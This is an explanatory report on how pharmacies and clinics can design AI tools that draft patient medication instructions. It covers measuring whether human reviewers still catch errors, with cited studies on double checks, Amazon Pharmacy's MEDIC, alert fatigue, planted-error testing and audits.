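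According to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, many clinicians see the main purpose of double checks as sharing responsibility for safe medication use. A reviewer who knows a colleague will read the draft after her has a reason to read it faster.

Nurses in the trial also had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, far more than they would have on a ward, so they were probably more alert than usual. The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines, but that included time spent handling them, so it is a poor guide to how long comparing text would take.

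Finding a second person can be difficult. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal unit in Malaysia that retrained its nurses and introduced a written procedure. Afterwards, nurses skipped the second check of the calculation for 95.3% of doses, up from 20.7%, mainly because no colleague was free. In another study, junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. Many pharmacies have only one pharmacist on duty.

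Some researchers want to end compulsory double checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites an evaluation of a policy that removed them for high-risk medicines. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase in the evaluation, which covered 4,417 children over 40 months. But if the error count came from staff reports, it could have missed errors that a second nurse would have found.

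*Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (Pharmacy Times, 2003) describes a study in which community pharmacists rechecked 5,700 finished prescriptions waiting for collection and found errors in 4.2% of them. A second check therefore catches errors that the normal process missed, but the figure doesn't show how many errors the second check also missed.

The kind of error also affects whether a reviewer catches it. In a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses but still missed many. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that nurses could find one of the two planted errors, a wrong vial, by comparing labels, but had to recognise the other, a wrong dose, from their own knowledge. Nurses caught the wrong dose less often. This suggests that a second reviewer of AI-written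 instructions will be more useful for catching "daily" written instead of "weekly" than for catching plausible but wrong advice about food.

### Asking the patient to repeat the instruction

In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to explain in their own words how they will take the medicine. This can reveal that the patient has misunderstood a correct instruction, which comparing texts cannot do. *Methotrexate Pneumonitis After a Low-Dose Medication Error* (Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a 68-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who misunderstood her directions and took methotrexate every day instead of once a week. The daily doses damaged her liver, blood and lungs.

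A patient can answer yes to "Do you understand?" or repeat "four tablets once a week" without understanding the instruction. A pharmacist could instead ask, "Which day will you take it, and how many tablets will you have taken by the end of the week?" The right total is four, but a patient who plans to take the tablets daily will say 28.

Teach-back is much less effective at catching the AI's own errors. If the approved instruction wrongly reads "once daily", the patient will repeat "once daily", and a pharmacist who doesn't have the prescription in front of her will think the conversation went well. Teach-back can catch these errors when the patient has another source of information. Someone whose eye doctor has just explained that the left eye needs treatment may well object to "right eye". But a patient might also assume that the printed text is correct or that the doctor changed the plan.

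Silva and colleagues' report shows that the misunderstanding happens, but a single case can't show how often teach-back would have exposed it, and it is even weaker evidence about instructions written by AI. Teach-back also needs a conversation, and patients who get their medicines by post may never speak with the pharmacist.

### Errors that pass every comparison

If the prescription is wrong, a faithful draft repeats the error. *Medication Error* (Singh and Handa, 2018) describes a patient who took methotrexate every day because of a mistake in the prescription itself. If an AI had rewritten that prescription in plain language, its "once daily" would have matched the original, and steps 2 to 5 would have found nothing wrong. Only step 1, checking whether the prescription makes sense, could have caught the error, and only if the reviewer knew that patients should not take methotrexate daily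 for conditions such as arthritis or psoriasis.

The other gap is a misreading that the reviewer and the AI share. *A Fatal Fate* (Khan, Batool and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in Karachi, not involving AI, in which a pharmacist misunderstood a prescription for methylcobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, and a 75-year-old woman took 200 mg of methotrexate instead. She developed severe mouth ulcers, kidney failure and sepsis. If an AI had made the same mistake with the drug's name, the pharmacist's reading would have matched the draft.

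A second reviewer only partly solves this problem. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that the same confusing label or bias can affect both people, even when they check independently. Two pharmacists who trained in Britain, for example, may both misread OD on an eye-drop prescription as "once a day." Knowing why the medicine was prescribed is often more useful than a second reading of the same shorthand. If the prescription says "for vitamin B12 deficiency," the reviewer can notice that methotrexate can't be right. If it gives no reason, she can ask the patient or the prescriber.

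## Building the tool so that fewer errors depend on the reader

Even a careful reviewer misses some errors, so the tool should make fewer errors and make the remaining ones easier to see. The developer first has to decide how much of the instruction a language model should write.

### Free rewriting or fixed parts

In free rewriting, an LLM reads the prescription and writes the whole instruction. Reis and colleagues used this method in Brazil and set the models' temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between runs, to zero or very close to it. This makes the output more predictable but not more accurate, because a model that fills a gap wrongly will tend to fill it the same way every time.

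The other method uses a model only to label words already in the prescription, such as the dose and frequency. Fixed rules then put the labeled parts together into a direction. The model can miss or mislabel a word, but it can't make up a dose. Any words the rules add come from a list that a pharmacist can inspect.

In Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, Mohsen Bayati, who helped design Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC, gives one reason to prefer this method. He says that training barely penalises an LLM for a small error such as changing "weekly" to "daily".

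Rules can also introduce errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a phone-based tool that uses a small language model to read prescriptions. With the larger of two models, all five dosing errors came from a rule meant to check the numbers. The rule searched 50 characters in each direction, far enough to reach other medicines on the page. It changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because it found "BD" (twice a day) in the metformin line.

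### One prescription through MEDIC

Pais and colleagues built MEDIC around fixed parts, and it works in three stages.

1. Hundreds of rules expand the shorthand and correct the spelling.
2. A small language model labels up to nine parts of the direction. These are the verb, dose, route, frequency and five kinds of auxiliary information. The model labels what the prescriber wrote, even if it is wrong.
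3. More rules fill gaps from a medication catalogue and arrange the parts in a standard order. The catalogue lists which parts each medicine's direction needs and, for some parts, the correct value, such as "chew" instead of "take".

The researchers trained the model on 1,000 directions that specialists had labelled and 10,000 artificial ones made by recombining parts of those directions. In a test, it mislabelled only 6 of 160,484 parts. But the test directions were also artificial and came from the same process, so we can infer little from the result about how the model would handle unusual wording from real prescribers.

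A guardrail is a fixed rule that stops the AI's output when a condition is met. MEDIC has five guardrails. The examples here are invented.

| MEDIC stops when | Example |
|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the catalogue | "Apply 1 tab daily" for a tablet the patient should swallow |
| A part has more than one value | "1 tab in the morning and 2 at bedtime" |
| There is a dose but no verb, and the medicine needs one | "10 mL bid", with no verb in the catalogue |
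| There is no frequency | "4 tabs po" |
| A tablet or capsule has no dose | "Take by mouth daily" |

Suppose a prescriber orders methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets and writes "4 tabs po", forgetting "once weekly". Stage 1 produces "4 tablets by mouth". Stage 2 labels the dose and the route, and stage 3 adds "take" from the catalogue. The frequency is still missing, so MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician has to find out what the prescriber meant. An LLM asked to write the whole direction could easily add "once daily".

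If the prescriber had written "4 tabs po daily" by mistake, every part would be present, and MEDIC would probably produce a clear but dangerous direction. None of the five guardrails would stop it unless the catalogue listed a frequency for methotrexate. A pharmacy could add a rule that stops any daily direction for methotrexate tablets, but someone has to think of each rule in advance.

### MEDIC's results in 2024

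Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Reviewers examined the systems' suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted those that would have led to a near miss if a technician had used them. A model given extra training on 1.5 million pairs of directions produced 1.51 times as many such suggestions as MEDIC (plausible range 1.03 to 2.31). The best version of Claude 2.1 produced 4.38 times as many as MEDIC (3.13 to 6.64).

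Amazon kept the numbers confidential, so we don't know how often MEDIC was wrong. The comparison with Claude was also uneven, because MEDIC could look up the medicine in its catalogue, while Claude's standard prompt didn't name the medicine.

The guardrails stopped MEDIC on about 20% of the prescriptions, a figure the researchers rounded to the nearest multiple of 20. The comparison counted these cases as error-free for MEDIC, although a technician would have had to type the direction and might have made a mistake. In the cases MEDIC did handle, the fine-tuned model had 0.58 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC.

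For every 100 potential near misses from MEDIC, the fine-tuned model had about 151. Only 58 of those were in the cases MEDIC handled, and the other 93 were in the roughly one-fifth of cases it refused. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from refusing those cases. Using the fine-tuned model but keeping only the directions that passed the guardrails might have worked better than either system, but Pais and colleagues do not report testing that combination.

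MEDIC then replaced Amazon Pharmacy's existing software for a trial period. Near misses involving directions fell by 33%, though this could also mean pharmacists caught fewer of the errors. Technicians adopted 28.5% more of the suggestions and edited 44.3% fewer of those they adopted. The suggestions may have been better, or technicians may have read them less closely. The researchers compared results before and after the switch without a control group, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed.

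When a technician rejected or heavily edited a suggestion, the case went to specialists, who looked for the cause and updated the catalogue or the training data. This process is useful for any such tool, but depends on people noticing the errors.

### Later work on extracting directions

No other pharmacy seems to have published a trial of MEDIC, but other researchers have developed the idea of extracting a direction's parts.

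Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues tested this on French dosing directions in *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025). Most of the researchers worked for Posos, the company whose existing software they used for comparison. In a first test with simple prompts, seven general-purpose LLMs got every part right in 6% to 51% of directions. Fine-tuned LLMs matched the Posos software, which combined a smaller language model with rules.

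The best approach combined the older system with an LLM. A separate program, trained on 600 outputs that people had marked correct or incorrect, estimated whether the older system had got a direction right. If the program's score was below 0.8, the direction also went to the LLM, and the software chose between the two answers. This combination was right for 91% of directions, so nearly one in ten still had an error. When both answers are wrong, choosing one is riskier than stopping.

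*Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) describes a method in which an LLM fills in a fixed form by following written rules. One rule is to read "X10" as 10 days unless the number is unusually large. This method is more flexible than MEDIC's labelling but less safe, because the LLM is still generating text and can enter a value that the prescription doesn't contain. A developer who uses it should have other software check that each value comes from the prescription.

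Some directions have no single right answer for a system to extract. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* gives the examples "as directed" and "take 1 pill a day. Take 2 pills a day", where a prescriber added a new direction without deleting the old one. MEDIC's guardrails should stop both, the first because it has no frequency and the second because it has two doses.

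### What the reviewer sees

The review screen should show the source prescription next to the draft, because reviewers will sometimes skip checking it if they have to open another window. For a fax or scanned page, the screen should show the original image, since the converted text may contain errors.

Anything on the screen besides the instructions can draw the reviewer's attention away from them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people checked shift plans with AI advice. The median share of eye fixations on the plan was 71.2% when the advice had no explanation and 63.5% when it had one. The explanations may have made some checking unnecessary, but they also drew people's eyes away from the plan. A paragraph explaining why the AI wrote "right eye" could similarly distract a pharmacist from the instructions.

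Marking differences is harder than it sounds. Software that compares "1 tab po bid" with "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day" word by word would highlight almost everything. The comparison has to match parts by meaning, as in this invented example for methotrexate:

| Part | Source prescription | AI-written instruction | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 4 tabs | 4 tablets | Same |
| Route | po | by mouth | Same |
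| Frequency | once weekly | once daily | Different |
| Duration | for 8 weeks | (none) | Missing |
| Food | (none) | with food | Added |

MEDIC has a similar function for catching technicians' typing errors. It runs the prescription and the typed direction through its first two stages and compares them part by part. If the prescribed dose is one tablet and the technician types "take two tablets", a warning appears before she finishes the line.

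Pais and colleagues tested this function on 795 errors that pharmacists had caught, and it flagged 95.1% of them. It was less effective for wrong verbs and dose forms because the catalogue was incomplete. The test included no errors that pharmacists had missed, and it didn't show how often the function would flag a correct direction. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the function performed differently in the working pharmacy than in the test, but they don't give the figure.

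Nobody seems to have tested whether marking differences helps reviewers catch more errors in patient instructions. It probably helps with the errors the software marks. But a busy reviewer may take "same" to mean she needn't read that row, and the label is wrong if the software has misread an abbreviation in the prescription.

Displaying the AI's uncertainty has a similar weakness, since in the pill experiment the graph showed high certainty when the AI approved a wrong medicine. Bobkova and colleagues used their confidence score in a better way, to select which directions needed a second reading.

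### Whether the reviewer should answer first

Software can also hide the draft until the reviewer has entered her own reading of the prescription. This would make the first step of the checking procedure compulsory, but research is mixed on whether people do better when they answer before seeing the AI's advice.

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of AI advice with 50 licensed US pharmacists. As in the group's 2025 experiment, the pharmacists compared a photograph of pills in a bottle with a reference picture. Each did 100 checks without AI, 100 with the AI's advice visible from the start, and 100 with the advice hidden until they had decided. In the hidden-advice set, a message asking the pharmacist to confirm or change the answer appeared only if the AI disagreed. The order of the three sets varied between pharmacists.

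The researchers again lowered the AI's accuracy to about 79%. After each AI-assisted check, the pharmacists got feedback and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how much this rating changed from one check to the next.

Overall, trust moved by about 6 points per check whether the advice came before or after the decision. It moved by an average of 15.8 points after the AI interrupted, compared with 2.8 when the AI agreed and nothing appeared.

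The timing of the AI's advice clearly affected trust only when the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle. Trust fell by 18.1 points when the AI interrupted a pharmacist who had correctly accepted the bottle, and by 16.0 points when the wrong advice had been visible from the start. It fell by 10.8 points when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle, so that no message appeared. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because they depend on what the pharmacists decided.

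As in 2025, the AI's mistakes affected trust more than its successes did (an average of 15.8 points versus 3.0). Both effects shrank as the pharmacists gained experience with the AI.

By the published counts, only 194 of the 1,031 interruptions analyzed followed a pharmacist's mistake. In the other 837 (81%), the pharmacist was right and the AI was wrong. It is reasonable to lose trust in a system whose interruptions are usually wrong. At the AI's normal accuracy, false interruptions would be much rarer.

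Kim and colleagues say that each set included 5 wrong bottles that the AI approved, but the reported totals fit 2, the number in the 2025 experiment. The totals for the AI's two kinds of mistake also seem to be swapped in the results table. Neither problem affects the 81%, but both make the results for wrongly approved bottles less reliable.

This paper's main limitation is that it reports trust but not how many wrong bottles were caught, so it can't show which timing is safer. Kim and colleagues describe two earlier studies that compared performance and found opposite results. In one, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's advice first, and those who had already given an answer rarely changed it.

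Answering first also doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before seeing the AI's estimate. They gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these matched their own initial errors. A pharmacist who has misread "tiw" as three times a day would probably be similarly reassured by a draft with the same mistake.

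The argument for having reviewers answer before they see the draft is strongest when the shorthand has more than one meaning. The reviewer could enter only the dose and frequency, which takes a few seconds, and the software could compare that entry with the draft. Doing this for every "1 tab po daily" would bring back much of the typing the tool was meant to save.

### A second AI as checker

A developer could also have a second AI check the first one's draft. The most favourable evidence for this comes from a related task, in which pharmacists look for mistakes in the prescription itself.

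Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested this at a Shanghai hospital. Their system used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and gave it the official package insert for each medicine. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions, 62 of which experts had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist used the AI and the other did not.

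| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught | 34 of 62 (55%) | 62 of 62 (100%) | 61 of 62 (98%) |
| Appropriate prescriptions passed | 142 of 151 (94%) | 136 of 151 (90%) | 146 of 151 (97%) |
| Average time | 2.33 minutes | (not counted) | 1.12 minutes |

The package inserts helped. Without them, the model made a false claim about 19.7% of the prescriptions, and with them about 4.7%.

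The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms and accepted 5. Experts later re-examined the disputed cases and judged 3 more prescriptions inappropriate. The published accuracy figures imply that these 3 were among the 5, so the pharmacists' judgement was probably better than it first appeared. However, the experts were no longer blinded for this second review.

The results are impressive, but the study can't show whether the pharmacists still looked for errors the AI might have missed, because the AI flagged every inappropriate prescription on the experts' original list. The pharmacists spent about half as long on each prescription, partly because the AI had already looked up the package insert. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check unflagged prescriptions too lightly, and recommend regular audits of those prescriptions.

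Other models have done much worse. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, which contained 270 known problems. The chatbots found between 45% and 70% of them. The lowest score came from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, so it is weak evidence about the company's current models. Liu's hospital sample also consisted mostly of one kind of problem, a medicine that didn't fit the diagnosis, and contained no dangerous drug interactions.

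Checking a patient instruction is easier in one way, because the checker can compare two texts and doesn't need to judge the treatment. But two AI systems, like two nurses, often miss the same errors. If both misread the same abbreviations, the second adds almost nothing. When Pais and colleagues tested models from three companies, the models shared several mistakes, so buying the checker from another company doesn't solve the problem.

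Sharing training data can have the same effect. Bobkova and colleagues fine-tuned their LLMs on directions that the older system had processed, so the LLMs may have learned some of its mistakes. A checker is more likely to catch different errors if it works differently, for example by looking up abbreviations in a fixed list and doses in a catalogue. It should also read the prescription rather than the first AI's interpretation of it.

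### When no warning appears

*When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026) argues that pharmacists may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a prescription is correct. The editorial contains no new data, but the students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues missed more errors when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software.

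Suppose 100 drafts contain errors and a reviewer catches 80 of them on her own, so 20 reach patients. The clinic adds a checker that flags 60 of the 100, and she corrects all of those. She now has to find the other 40 without help:

| Share of unflagged errors she catches | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|
| 80%, as before | 8 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 30% | 28 |

The figures are invented, but they show that a checker can make the system less safe even if everything it flags is a real error. The reviewer's catch rate may also fall even if she stays attentive, because the errors a checker misses could be harder than average for her too. A checker that flags 90 of the 100 errors greatly limits this problem, because only 10 would reach patients even if she missed all the rest.

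### Pauses, confirmations and ignored alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings without reading them after seeing too many that are false or unimportant. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compares an LLM-based checker with an older rule-based system and warns that a high share of false alerts could lead pharmacists to ignore valid ones.

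A checker that seems accurate in a trial can still produce mostly false alerts in ordinary work if errors are rarer there. In the Shanghai study, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and about 80% of the AI's alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that only 35% of its alerts would be correct if 5% of prescriptions had errors. If 1% had errors, the same calculation gives about 9%, so a pharmacist would dismiss about ten false alerts for every real one.

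The Shanghai pharmacists accepted 86% of the alerts, which shows no sign of alert fatigue, but the study was short and they saw only 77 alerts, most of them correct. Lyell's students also followed most of the false alerts they saw. People may trust alerts too much at first and too little after seeing many false ones, but neither study lasted long enough to show such a change.

No study seems to have tested forcing reviewers of AI-written instructions to pause. A five-second delay before the "approve" button works would add about 17 minutes to a day with 200 drafts, and reviewers could spend those seconds looking at something else. In laboratory searches for rare targets, forcing people to slow down did not solve the problem of missed targets. Letting them correct a hasty answer worked better in one small experiment, so giving reviewers a short time to undo an approval may be more useful than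 delaying it.

Confirmation boxes have a similar weakness. If "Are you sure?" appears on every draft, the answer is almost always yes, and reviewers soon click it out of habit. It is better to ask a question that the reviewer has to answer from the prescription, such as "How many tablets will the patient take each week?" Because this takes more effort, a pharmacy should save such questions for a few high-alert medicines.

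When one of MEDIC's guardrails stops a suggestion, the technician has no draft to approve and has to write the direction herself, so the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone responding to an alert. This adds typing time on about a fifth of prescriptions, and a pharmacist still has to check the result because people make typing errors too.

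## How to measure whether reviewers still catch errors

A pharmacy usually has figures for the number of near misses and the share of AI drafts that staff edit. Both fall when the AI writes better drafts, but they also fall when staff read the drafts less closely.

### What a fall in near misses can mean

When Amazon Pharmacy switched to MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33%. The count that Pais and colleagues used includes only the errors that pharmacists caught, so a fall of a third could come about in three ways (the figures are invented):

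| | Before | Better drafts | Less careful pharmacists | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reaching the pharmacist | 100 | 67 | 100 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Near misses logged | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors reaching patients | 10 | 7 | 40 | 20 |

The last three columns have the same near-miss log, yet the number of errors that reach patients ranges from 7 to 40.

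Technicians also edited 44.3% fewer of the suggestions they adopted. That figure covers everything from major rewrites to formatting changes, so part of the drop may be only because MEDIC's wording was closer to the pharmacy's house style.

The two figures are more informative together. If technicians had merely stopped correcting mistakes, more errors would have reached the pharmacists, and attentive pharmacists would have sent more directions back. Near misses fell instead, so careless reading could explain both results only if the pharmacists had also become careless enough to hide the extra errors. Better drafts are a simpler explanation. MEDIC's warnings about typing errors, which ran during the trial, could also have reduced near misses by alerting technicians to mistakes before a pharmacist saw the direction.

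It is harder to say how much of the 33% was a real improvement. Pais and colleagues left the old software out of their offline comparison because they could not reproduce it accurately, so there is no separate measure of how much better MEDIC's text was than the old software's. Testing the pharmacists with the same kinds of known error before and after the switch would have shown whether their detection rate had changed.

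### Planted errors in airports and hospitals

A seeded error is one that somebody deliberately adds to the drafts. Because the number of seeded errors is known, the share that reviewers catch directly measures their detection rate.

Airports do this routinely. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that these images also let screeners see threats more often and give them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. At many airports, under European Union rules, a screener who catches too few of the projected threats must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

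Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the false threat images, they judged that about 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. Noticing a false gun because it seems to float doesn't show that a screener would notice a real one, so the 88% may overstate how often screeners catch real threats, though the study did not test this.

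Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours and missed only 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its daily work.

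The laboratory session and daily work differed in the number of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust a training exercise in which half the instructions are wrong. A pharmacist who does well on it may catch far fewer errors in her normal queue, so the seeded errors should go in that queue.

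Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, put faulty radiotherapy plans into the weekly meetings where doctors review each other's plans. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. In a commentary, *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, Chera, Potters and Marks (2020) point out that the detection rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as more of the senior doctors learned about the study. They also report a detection rate of 75% in the first half-hour of a meeting and 25% in the last.

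The study closest to prescription review took place in 57 Dutch hospital pharmacies. In *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013) invented patients whose records contained 40 prescribing errors, such as wrong doses and harmful combinations of medicines. They asked pharmacists and technicians to treat the patients as real, and the staff found 59% of the errors. These were prescribers' mistakes, not mistranslated directions, so the figure is not an estimate for AI-written instructions. It does show that trained staff can miss about two in five errors even when they know they are being tested.

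Pharmacy staff in simulations do somewhat better. *A room of errors simulation to improve pharmacy operators' knowledge* tested people who prepare cancer drugs and reports a detection rate of about 70%. It cites earlier pharmacy simulations with rates between 52% and 79%.

### Choosing the errors to plant

The log of past near misses is the easiest place to find example errors, but a test made only from that log would leave out the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. Patient complaints and audits of approved instructions can supply some of these, and a pharmacist can write others, such as a dropped "for 7 days" or an invented "with food".

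Detection varies so much between kinds of error that a single overall rate can mislead. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* describes a similar test in which physicists reviewed software-generated plans. Without a checklist, 25% of them noticed that the dose was set too high or too low, and with one, 75% did. A pharmacy should therefore report at least two rates, one for errors a reviewer can find by comparing the draft with the prescription and one for errors she can recognise only if she knows the medicine.

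The person who plants the error can avoid the airports' problem with unconvincing fakes by changing one detail in a genuine AI draft and keeping the AI's usual wording. The draft should join the queue after the tool's automatic checks and contain an error those checks would miss, so that the test measures the reviewers rather than the software.

The pharmacy also has to decide what counts as a catch. An error should count as caught only if the reviewer stops or corrects the wrong text. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud but, distracted by their surroundings, approved all the scans anyway.

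### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The safest method is to plant the error in instructions for an invented patient, so no real patient can receive the medicine. Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and record number, and kept the cases out of official reports. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

In a pharmacy, the software can mark each planted draft in a field hidden from reviewers and block its label from printing. It should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer approves, edits, rejects or queries the draft. Otherwise, a pharmacist may call a real prescriber about a patient who does not exist. At the end of each day, someone should account for every planted draft.

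Precautions to protect patients can distort the test's result. Talcott and colleagues put most of their planted errors into palliative cases, to avoid the risk of a living patient receiving a faulty treatment. Chera and colleagues suspect that doctors gave those cases less scrutiny, which would have lowered the detection rate. A pharmacy that planted errors only in prescriptions for harmless medicines would have the same problem and learn little about how well reviewers catch errors with methotrexate or insulin. It can test dangerous medicines too if it uses invented patients.

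### How often to plant them, and what to tell staff

A clinic with 200 drafts a day might plant one error each working day, or about 20 a month. If the AI makes a mistake in 0.5% of drafts, reviewers would then see two errors a day instead of one. Evans and colleagues raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1% and thought the change was too small to affect how the radiologists read them.

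Planting more errors gives a more precise detection rate and may keep reviewers more alert, which is one reason airports do it. But the rate is then measured on a queue with many errors. A clinic that planted ten errors a day in January and none for the rest of the year could not assume that its January detection rate still held in June.

Reviewers should know from the start that the clinic plants errors, but not when. All the radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent. Secrecy is also hard to keep up, and once news of the test spreads, detection may jump for that reason alone, as it may have done in the radiotherapy meetings. Telling reviewers at the start probably makes them a little more careful, but the effect is present throughout, so a later fall in the detection rate is easier to interpret.

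If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewers could be missing about half of all errors or only one in seven. Catching 70 of 100 planted errors narrows the interval to about 60% to 78%.

Twenty planted errors a month are enough to reveal a serious problem in a team but far too few to rank its members. In a team of four, each reviewer would see about five, and the difference between catching three and catching four could easily be chance. The pharmacy should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who queries every instruction will catch every planted error.

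### Auditing approved instructions

In addition to testing reviewers with planted errors, an organization can audit the instructions patients receive. An auditor takes a random sample of approved instructions and compares each with the original prescription, without knowing who approved the instructions.

It is tempting to conclude from an audit of 300 instructions with no errors that there are none to find. But if 1% of all approved instructions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. A clean audit of that size therefore leaves a true rate of about 1% possible, and in a clinic that sends out 200 instructions a day, that would be two wrong instructions every day. There is a simple rule for this calculation, which is to divide 3 by the number of texts checked:

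| Texts audited, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who catches only 80% of them has in effect examined 240 texts, and the ceiling rises to 1.25%.

If one prescription in five is for a high-alert medicine, a sample of 300 contains only about 60 such prescriptions. The first row then applies, and the audit can't rule out a 5% error rate among the instructions that could do the most harm. High-alert medicines therefore need a separate, larger sample.

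An audit of approved text also can't distinguish a good AI from a good reviewer, because either one produces clean instructions. To measure the detection rate, auditors need the AI's original drafts to see which errors the reviewer removed. If 0.5% of drafts contain mistakes, they would have to check 4,000 drafts to find 20 with mistakes. Planting errors takes far less work, but the errors auditors find are ones the AI actually made, which makes them very good examples to plant in the next round.

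### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can check the same drafts separately and use the overlap between the errors they find to estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

Say one pharmacist finds 12 errors and a colleague finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. Of the colleague's 10 errors, the first pharmacist had found 6, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general:

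Estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

Together, the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, and they missed an estimated 4, for a total of 20. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With an overlap of 5 instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and with an overlap of 7 it would be about 17.

The method assumes that the errors one person misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. This assumption often fails with AI-written text, because the same misleading draft can lead both people to make the same mistake. Suppose the batch also contained 10 eye-drop instructions in which the AI had misread "OD", and both pharmacists misread it the same way. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 20 errors, with 4 missed by both. The batch would actually contain 30 errors, with 14 missed by both,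 and the first pharmacist's detection rate would be 40%, not 60%.

This happened on a small scale in the hazard tests of the radiotherapy planning tool. One set of plans had a single planted error (some scan images were missing), and none of the physicists noticed it. Two of them could have compared their lists of errors, found both empty and concluded that the plans were fine.

The estimate will also be too low if the second pharmacist sees the first one's list, because the overlap between their lists grows and the formula then gives a smaller number of remaining errors. It can be too high when the two are good at different things. If one knows eye drops well and the other knows insulin, their lists will have little in common even if together they found every error. On AI-written text the undercount is probably the greater danger, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. Planting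 a few errors that could deceive both reviewers would show how far off the estimate is.

### What time on screen can rule out

Many programs record when a reviewer opens a draft and when she approves it. Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or 4 words a second, so a 60-word instruction takes about 15 seconds. A reviewer who approved it after 3 seconds had time to read about 12 words. Even at twice the normal speed, she could not have read it all, let alone compared it with the prescription.

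A review time can be short enough to rule out a full reading, but no review time can confirm that one took place. In 15 seconds, a reviewer may have read every word of the draft without looking at the prescription, or she may have been answering a question from a colleague.

The minimum review time has to depend on the length of the text. Three seconds is enough to read "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day", so a pharmacy that flagged every three-second approval would mostly flag routine tablet instructions. The software should also start timing when the reviewer switches to a draft, rather than when its window opens. Otherwise, a reviewer who opens ten drafts in separate windows and approves them one after another will seem to have spent a long time on the last.

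Such records would help check clinicians' own accounts of their reviewing, such as the 70% line-by-line checking that Romanian hospital staff reported to Stoiacovici and colleagues. If a hospital found that half its approvals were too fast for a full reading, it would know that a similar estimate from its own staff was too high.

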